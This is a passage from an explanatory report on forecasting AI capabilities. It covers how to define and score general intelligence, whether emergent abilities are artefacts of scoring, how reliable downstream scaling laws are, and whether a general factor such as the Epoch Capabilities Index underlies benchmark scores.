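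A team of agents that all run on one model falls between the two pictures. Typically one copy of the model divides up a job and other copies each take a part. As long as each copy gets a limited task and then stops, the team is organised much as Drexler imagined. But nobody built the translator and the circuit designer separately, since their skills come from the same model. The copies also share their weaknesses, so if the model misreads a certain kind of chart, a copy that checks another copy's work will probably misread it too. A team that works for weeks on an open-ended goal is, for most practical purposes, a single general agent.

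For forecasting, where a system's competence comes from matters more than how the system is organised. When one model underlies every service, a better model can improve all of them at once, and a single trend may help forecast progress in many fields. Separately built services would each have their own data and trend, so rapid progress in one would be a poor guide to progress in the rest.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose the components. They acknowledge that the result then depends on the software around the model, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. That seems acceptable if the question is what work AI can do, and in that case a team should count as one system.

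### Why the way of adding up scores matters

Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time in each of ten domains, and its failures in one are independent of its failures in the others. Its average success rate is 90%, but its chance of succeeding in all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A project that draws on only three of the domains would succeed about 73% of the time. To succeed in all ten 90% of the time, the system would need a success rate of about 99% in each. Independence is a simplification. If the failures always happened together, the system would succeed in all ten domains 90% of the time, and if no two ever happened together, it would never succeed in all ten.

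In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) criticised the plain average used by Hendrycks and colleagues because it lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) similarly objected to equal weights, because a system that scores 90% on processing speed earns nine points towards general intelligence even if it cannot retain anything new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile of domain scores along with the total.

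Fourati's alternative uses the generalised mean of the domain scores s1 to sn:

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + ... + sn^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Two scores of 50% give 50% for any p. Scores of 90% and 10% also average 50%, but their geometric mean is 30%, their harmonic mean 18% and their minimum 10%.

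To avoid choosing one exponent, Fourati averaged the result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Weakest domain | Fourati's integrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total in the table of Hendrycks and colleagues.)

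The criticism of the average is sound, but the replacement is too sensitive to a single very low score. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati substituted a tiny positive number for GPT-5's zero on memory storage, and the 16% depends entirely on that number. A score of 1% on memory storage, an improvement no user would notice, would have raised the geometric mean to about 39%. The integrated score is less sensitive, but it would still give a little under 40% to a system with perfect marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth.

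The result of a strict mean also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati applied the geometric mean within the domains, GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from 60% to nearly zero, because it had full marks for transcribing speech but none for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm or judging music. A near-zero score is an odd result for a system that is supposed to do office work.

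The best summary depends on whether a given job requires the abilities to work together, and on whether one ability can stand in for another. A search engine, for example, can make up for a poor memory for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that feeding a model ever longer transcripts of its past work fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. People use notebooks too, so relying on a workaround doesn't in itself disqualify a system. Finding out whether the workaround is good enough requires testing the system on the whole job, and Burnell and colleagues accept that tests of separate faculties can't replace such a test.

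### Requirements that can be tested

None of these definitions is complete enough to be the target of a forecast on its own, but together they suggest six requirements. For each requirement, the system may be one model or a team of models and may use the tools a human worker would have, but it may not be rebuilt between tasks.

1. Breadth: on a list of cognitive tasks from many occupations, fixed in advance, the system does at least as well as the median skilled worker on the great majority. Testers report each field separately, so that excellent programming cannot hide poor bookkeeping.
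2. Reliability: the system succeeds nearly every time it attempts the same task. Burnell and colleagues warn that results can differ wildly from one run to the next, particularly on tasks with many steps, so a single success proves little.
3. Long tasks: the system finishes jobs that take a skilled person days or weeks, without anyone stepping in to correct it or to remind it of the goal.
4. Unfamiliar tasks: it copes with kinds of work that its developers did not prepare it for. The testers have to write these tasks themselves and keep them private, since a model that has already seen the solutions may only be remembering them.
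5. Learning from experience: it gets better at a job by doing it, and still applies in the following month a correction that it received in this one. New human employees with the same instructions and the same amount of practice provide the comparison.
6. Judgment without quick feedback: it chooses well where the result arrives late or remains open to dispute, as when a scientist decides which line of research to pursue. The AI Futures Project models this "research taste" separately from coding ability. Testers can have experts grade the choices without knowing who made them, or use past decisions whose outcomes the model cannot have seen. Both methods are slow, and experts may disagree about what a good choice would have been.

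## Can performance on a task be predicted from training compute?

Scaling laws let a developer forecast a model's loss from models trained with less compute. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder. Forecasts for some tasks come within a few percentage points, but on other tasks the lower-compute models all score about as well as guessing, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

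### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. As training compute increases, scores on tasks that test such an ability stay near the level of guessing and then climb steeply. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on the 2022 list.

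The Word in Context benchmark shows how extrapolation can fail. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at full size, and its developers suspected the network's design and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's compute, although extrapolating from GPT-3's flat results would have predicted another failure.

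Some techniques also worked only on large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Further training on written instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though another team soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues stressed that such thresholds are not fixed, since better data might lower them. Their compute figures are for 2022 models and are a poor guide to how much compute an ability needs today.

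### Smooth progress under a strict scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Under exact match, an answer earns a point only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer the numbers are:

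| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact-match success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Each row adds 0.15 to the chance of getting a token right, and the average number of wrong tokens falls by a constant amount. Exact-match success barely changes at first, then rises from 11% to 60%. Test size also matters, because with only 100 questions the model in the top row would score zero about nine times in ten and seem to lack the ability altogether.

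Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledged that errors are not really independent, but the approximation matched their results. They rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by how many tokens were wrong, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing harsh scoring rules.

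Their other evidence came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules, exact match and a point for choosing the right option, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had labelled there. That figure would be weaker evidence if those two rules were also by far the most common. But the team also rescored LaMDA on tasks where it had shown jumps, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for the options.

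### What a smoother measure leaves open

The argument that the scoring rule creates the abruptness is convincing, at least for arithmetic, but it is less helpful for forecasting. Someone who wants a model to do their accounts needs every digit to be right, so exact match measures what matters to them, even if its curve is misleading. Forecasting exact match from per-token accuracy also magnifies errors. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and the model reaches 0.93, exact-match success on a ten-token answer is 48% instead of 60%.

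Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer to get entirely right. They also could not tell from the improving loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

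Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps in performance that persisted across different metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they scored partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If they are right, a developer whose small models all have losses above that level can accurately forecast a larger model's loss and still not know whether it will have the ability.

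*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. This makes it harder to attribute every jump to scoring, although a sudden change in a small model's vocabulary is very different from a sudden ability to do useful work. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that scores must also be compared with a baseline relevant to the task. For example, a smooth rise from 5% to 25% on a four-option test would not show that a model had mastered anything, because random guessing scores about 25%.

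### How a multiple-choice score loses track of compute

Multiple-choice tests look as if they should be easy to forecast, since there is no long answer in which errors can multiply. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five model families on twelve such benchmarks and found out where the predictability goes. A score is the result of four steps:

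1. The model gives the right answer a log probability, measured against everything it could have written. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. The scoring software converts the log probability into an ordinary probability.
3. It divides this by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. It awards a point if the right answer has the largest share.

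For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how strongly the result of each scoring step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Converting the results to ordinary probabilities did not change the ranking of models. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the proportion to about 40%, and scoring the answers reduced it further.

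Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict because it also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The right option has half of the total, so the answer is marked correct. A larger model gives the right option 0.04 and the wrong ones 0.05, 0.005 and 0.005. The probability of the right option has doubled, and the loss on it is 0.69 lower. But its share of the total is now 40%, while the most likely wrong option has 50%, so the answer is marked wrong. If the other 60% had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the same 40% share would have been enough for a correct answer.

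Larger models tend to raise the probability of right and wrong options together. A model that has learned to answer a question about planets with the name of a planet will give every planet on the list a higher probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the lost correlation with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but did not show that such trends would extrapolate.

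These correlations describe single questions, but forecasters usually want to predict the average over a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that shifts among the wrong options do not cancel out in the average as random noise would, because the scoring rule is not linear. The only way to find out how much these shifts worsen a forecast of the average is to test actual forecasts.

### How often the curves hold

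Researchers forecast benchmark scores from training compute in two ways. In the two-stage method, which Meta used for Llama 3, they fit one curve to predict loss from compute (often the loss on the benchmark's correct answers) and another to predict the score from loss. In the direct method, they predict the score directly from compute.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the relationship between a model's loss and its score on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, as models improved, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

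Seemingly minor choices could change the result. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described scene continues, models trained on two web collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured their loss on web text. When they measured loss on code instead, one collection looked much better. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models gave a clean curve while another's rose and fell. The differences between the groups included the number of answer options. One set of models seemed to show no trend on a yes-or-no reading test because their losses covered too narrow a range.

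Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained 130 models at Apple, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and fitted this direct law to each of twelve benchmarks:

−log Q = A/C^α

Benchmark accuracy can be modelled with the power law −log Q = A·C^(−α). Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose ten times as much compute halves −log Q, which corresponds to an α of about 0.3. Accuracy that starts at 5% then rises to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83% with successive tenfold increases in compute. The gains grow at first and then shrink, so accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

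The law was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and then used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-stage method apparently did worse because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

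| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Loss on a chosen body of text | Training compute |
| Tasks | 46 | 12 |
| Models | Existing ones, from several training datasets | New ones, from one recipe and, in the main test, one data mixture |
| Models near chance | Included | Left out of the fit |
| What they checked | Whether the curve has a simple shape | Error on larger models |
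| Result | 18 of 46 tasks predictable | Average error of 2.0 points at up to 6.7 times the compute |

Both results can be right because they apply to different conditions. The 39% applies when a researcher picks an established task and a reasonable set-up and hopes for a smooth curve. One developer can achieve the 2-point error by keeping the recipe and data fixed and predicting performance on popular benchmarks where the small models have already begun to succeed. Krajewski and colleagues report that their law becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task, and that when they trained on web text alone, results on code and mathematics fell to chance.

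Some of the irregular tasks might also prove more predictable with more careful work. In their later paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues observed that forecasts of task scores have the same tuning problems as the loss curves they are based on, plus additional ones.

A 6.7-fold increase in compute is also a short range for a forecast. The compute of the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, so an increase of that size takes about 14 months. Some forecasts cover a longer range. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from much smaller models, the smallest of which used about a thousandth of the compute, although it noted that models could get worse at individual problems while the average improved.

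In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead performance can be predicted from training compute when a model has to write out a solution. They predicted the success rate of the model with the most compute in one family on school and competition mathematics, using only the models trained with less. Forecasts from compute were reliable if the largest training run among those models used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. They also tried predicting from the probability that models gave to worked reference solutions. The fitted constants of this second method were stable even with models trained on about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall.

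### Forecasts for models that still score near zero

The direct law's success depends on leaving out models near chance, which are the only models available before an ability appears. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to learn something from them. They make a benchmark easier by degrees, for example by showing the model the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. A model that solves nothing unaided may solve a fair number of problems with half the solution in view. In a simplified form, the law they fit is:

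accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(b1·C + b2·H + b3))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and b1, b2 and b3 are fitted constants. The full version adds a lower and an upper limit. Help and compute enter the formula in the same way, so a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Results from small models with plenty of help show the shape of the curve, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model without help.

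On GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, which scored 25.9%. The prediction was within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. They gave hints differently in this test, by letting a stronger model that could see the solution influence each token. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one family, the ordinary law, fitted to the two smallest models, predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

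This method is probably the most useful advance for anyone worried about abilities appearing without warning, and its thousandfold range covers more than four years of growth in training compute at the recent pace. There is still little evidence for it. Only one of the five model families was a proper series trained on one data recipe, and its largest model used roughly a thousandth of the compute of the biggest training runs. The researchers also had to train several copies of most of the small models, because the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when they used a single copy of each. The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, which is easy to supply for school mathematics and much harder for research that nobody has done yet.

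Hu and colleagues instead forecast a model's later task scores from the start of its training run. Their predictor is a small neural network trained on 144 earlier runs to predict how scores change on 66 tasks. It uses the model's scores from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Its average error over the remaining 80% was 1.99 points. Standard S-shaped curves relating average loss to accuracy had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true later losses. The predictor's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, as ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

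An experiment with cut-down versions of the predictor supports the view that averaging the loss discards information. On eight of ten standard benchmarks, a version given only past scores outperformed one given past scores and the average loss. The full version, with separate token probabilities, outperformed both on all ten. The developer has to pay for a fifth of the run before getting a forecast, so the method is better for deciding whether to stop a run than whether to start one.

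### Why models with equal compute get unequal scores

All these laws use pretraining compute and leave out post-training. Two companies could start from copies of the same pretrained model. One might train its copy only to follow instructions, while the other also rewards its copy for correct answers to many mathematics problems. The laws would predict the same mathematics score for both models because their pretraining was identical, but the second would probably be much better at mathematics.

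A raw pretrained model continues a text in the most likely way, which is often not the most useful. It may have learned how to solve an equation and still respond to one by writing another exercise, because textbooks print exercises in lists. Post-training can make solving the equation the usual response, and can teach the model to work in steps and check its results. It helps less when the answer depends on whether the model learned a particular fact in pretraining. This fits the contrast Zhang and colleagues found between knowledge and mathematics. Raw pretrained models also scored well below the best post-trained ones on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

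Models with the same training compute can also score differently because they use different amounts of inference compute. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time. If a program can check the answers and pick out a correct one, the model's score rises accordingly, with no change in training compute. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to cover repeated attempts at programming problems, but they used only pretrained models and warned that later training might require extra terms.

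Zhang and colleagues estimated a boundary along the upper edge of this spread, using quantile regression to fit a curve with 98% of the points below it. The method penalises a curve 49 times as heavily for being too low as for being too high by the same amount, which pushes it up towards the best models. At 10^24 FLOP of pretraining compute, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A developer could hope to reach these scores with good post-training of the kind in use when the models came out, but a typical model would score lower.

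In checks on later models, the share of models below the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Knowing compute evidently improves the prediction, but by less than the regularity of the loss curves might suggest. Compute also predicted what models could score after post-training better than it predicted their scores before it. Among models that had only been pretrained, one with more compute quite often scored lower than one with less, while the upper edge of post-trained models' scores rose much more steadily with compute.

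Finding where a particular model lies within that spread requires examining the model itself. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger model), rather than having it solve problems. They measure how well it predicts each token, with more weight on informative tokens such as rare words. They tested this on 18 reasoning models from six families with six kinds of post-training. A combination of these measures ranked the models on hard benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.81 with their true order, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was 0.36.

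Within a single training run, the same approach forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. But for comparing models, a single measure chosen without seeing results on the target benchmarks reached only 0.54. The successful combination first had to learn from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and it predicts how the models rank, not how many problems each will solve.

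## Do abilities in different domains improve together?

Forecasting one benchmark at a time is a slow way to predict broad competence, because most cognitive work has no benchmark. But a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and general knowledge too, and many researchers conclude that a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models. If so, a few benchmarks would be enough to estimate a model's level on that factor, and researchers could use the factor's trend to forecast performance on untested tasks.

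Solid statistical evidence shows that scores rise together across the tests and models researchers have examined. Extending this finding to untested work requires an assumption about why they do.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compiles the scores of 77 openly available pretrained models on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The models came from 21 families, each a set that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes.

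They analysed the scores with principal component analysis. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. If the eight benchmarks measured unrelated things and scores varied equally on each, every component would account for about an eighth of the variation.

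The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. All eight benchmarks had positive weights in the first component, so doing better on any of them raises a model's score on it. The second component mostly separated models that were good at mathematics and programming from the rest, and the third reflected programming ability. Ruan and colleagues cite similar earlier results, including Ilić's finding that a single factor explained 85% of the variation in performance on two public leaderboards.

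The connection with scaling laws comes from comparing models within a family. There, a model's position S on each component rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. Multiplying compute by the same factor moved Meta's Llama-2 models nearly four times as far up the first component as Meta's older OPT models. In the twelve families plotted, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. However, some families have only three or four models, and a straight line can easily fit so few points closely.

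Ruan and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on a new task from its position on the first three components. They call this an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of training a new series. For four tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent, they fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. The root mean square error for three-digit subtraction was 13 percentage points, compared with 27 for a prediction from training compute. For unscrambling words, the errors were 5 and 11 points. Predictions from compute were worse, probably because the same amount of compute produces more ability in some model families than in others, and benchmark scores already reflect that difference.

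### From exam questions to agents

AgentBench and AgentBoard test AI agents on tasks that require acting over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues held out the agent scores of the best performers (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard) and predicted them from weaker models' agent scores and all the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard.

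That is impressive for a method that needs no information about GPT-4's training, but it rests on three held-out results. It is also weaker evidence for a general factor than it looks, because HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had the largest weight in both predictions. On AgentBoard, the weight on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, was slightly below zero. So programming tests were good at predicting the agent tests of the time, and a forecaster who had picked a few benchmarks without HumanEval might have done much worse.

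### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

Ruan and colleagues had an almost complete table of scores. Over longer periods the table is mostly empty, because developers stop running saturated benchmarks and nobody goes back to run the new ones on old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by borrowing from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Their method became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. The formula is:

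score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, which is the same number on every benchmark, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for odd problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are very different.

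| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI distinguishes models of nearly equal ability much better, but only within a narrow range of ability. Models below that range all score close to 0%, and those above it close to 100%.

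Models that have taken more than one benchmark provide the link between benchmarks. Suppose there are two tests, each with a slope of 0.1, and three models:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

Model A's ability equals the difficulty of the easy test. The formula places model B 20 points above that difficulty because B scored 88% on the easy test, and 20 points below the difficulty of the hard test because B scored 12% on it. The hard test is therefore 40 points more difficult than the easy one. Model C's ability equals the difficulty of the hard test, so C is 40 points above A, although the two never took the same test. By the same formula, C would score about 98% on the easy test and A about 2% on the hard one.

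The estimates in this example all depend on B's scores. If B had scored 27% on the hard test, perhaps because its developer had trained it for that subject, the test's difficulty would appear to be only 10 points above B's ability. C's estimated ability would then drop by 10 points, even though C's own score had not changed. The real index has many models that link benchmarks as B does, so one unusual score has less effect. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks and fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

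The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Since November 2026, it has used a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model.

A single ability number per model reproduces the actual benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. This measure is not part of the index, but the ability number explained 85% of the variation in its logarithm, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

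### What remains after the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component, again with positive weights, captured about half of the variation, well below Ruan's 80%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Epoch's benchmarks were newer and more varied, and its analysts had to estimate many missing scores.

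Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and it was borderline. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the paper's title. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

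The pattern has partly lasted. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models of most generations did better on software benchmarks than their overall score implied, though the shortfall in mathematics may be closing. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. That three-point gap is small, equal to less than three months of frontier progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

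These subject scores can't show whether mathematics and programming improve at the same rate, because the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The scores can show that one company's models are unusually good at mathematics, or that they made a one-off jump, but the scaling removes any long-run difference between subjects.

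### Scores can rise together without any transfer

Unrelated skills can appear to share a general factor simply because they all improve over time. Suppose developers work on ten unrelated skills, and each improves by one unit a year. Around that trend, models vary independently in each skill, with a standard deviation of half a unit. Among models released evenly over six years, any two skills will have a correlation of about 0.92, and the first principal component will account for about 93% of the variation. Among models released evenly within a single year, the correlation falls to 0.25 and the first component's share to about a third.

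Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small gap is weaker evidence for a general factor than it looks because, as Epoch warns, benchmarks whose results span many years will tend to agree. METR's measurements, for example, run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

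Release dates can't fully explain why abilities improve together, because models in one family usually come out at the same time, and those trained with more compute still do better across domains. Compute is a common cause of these gains, but that is different from transfer between domains. A larger network may learn more algebra and more French from the same text without either one helping the other.

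*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look nearly the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which all rise because customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

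Abilities in different domains may improve together because they share an underlying cause, or because developers train models in each domain. The difference hardly matters for predicting scores on the kinds of task that developers already pay to improve, since those trends can be extrapolated in either case as long as the funding continues. But broad competence includes unfamiliar work, and existing trends are of little use for predicting performance on that work unless the abilities share an underlying cause. If the gains come from training in each domain, a model will be good at insurance claims only if somebody has trained it on them.

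An experiment could test whether reinforcement learning in one domain improves abilities in others. Researchers would train one copy of a pretrained model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, give a control copy the same amount of unrelated training, and test both copies and the original model on law, planning and chemistry. If the mathematics-trained copy improved in those subjects, and by more than the control, that would show transfer. Comparisons between commercial models are a poor substitute because their developers train on many subjects at once and rarely publish the mixture.

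The limited evidence from those comparisons weakly favours the contingent world. Claude's profile is one piece of that evidence. Another is that developers spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which would be an odd use of money if training on mathematics made models good at everything. Epoch AI points out that developers might do this even if skills transferred very well between domains.

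The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 provided a rough natural experiment, because developers began using much more reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks where a program could check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress then sped up on the ECI, on METR's task lengths and on an index of mathematics tests, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, which also tests programming but gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The gains may therefore have failed to transfer even to closely related tasks. However, there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest acceleration.

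Ruan and colleagues established their main result on models that had only been pretrained on broad collections of text, which would tend to improve many abilities at once. They found a similar pattern in models with further training, but those models dated from 2023 and early 2024. As more of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on chosen tasks, the correlations from that period may become less useful for forecasting.

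### Abilities outside the tests

A general factor describes only the benchmarks used to compute it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and fall far short of covering economically useful work. In Epoch's component analysis, twelve benchmarks carried 80% of the weight in the first component. Three of them test mathematics and at least four test programming. Two of the mathematics benchmarks are different tiers of the same collection, FrontierMath. The method counts each benchmark separately, so splitting one into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the index.

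This kind of analysis also has difficulty detecting an ability that only one benchmark measures, because the scores have nothing to correlate with and look like noise. It cannot detect abilities that no benchmark measures. Hendrycks and colleagues rated GPT-5 far ahead of GPT-4 in mathematics but no better at storing new memories. A factor computed from mathematics, programming and knowledge tests would have shown a large general advance.

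Learning from experience is a similar case. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve at a hard task with repeated attempts, and reported that they seem to struggle to do so.

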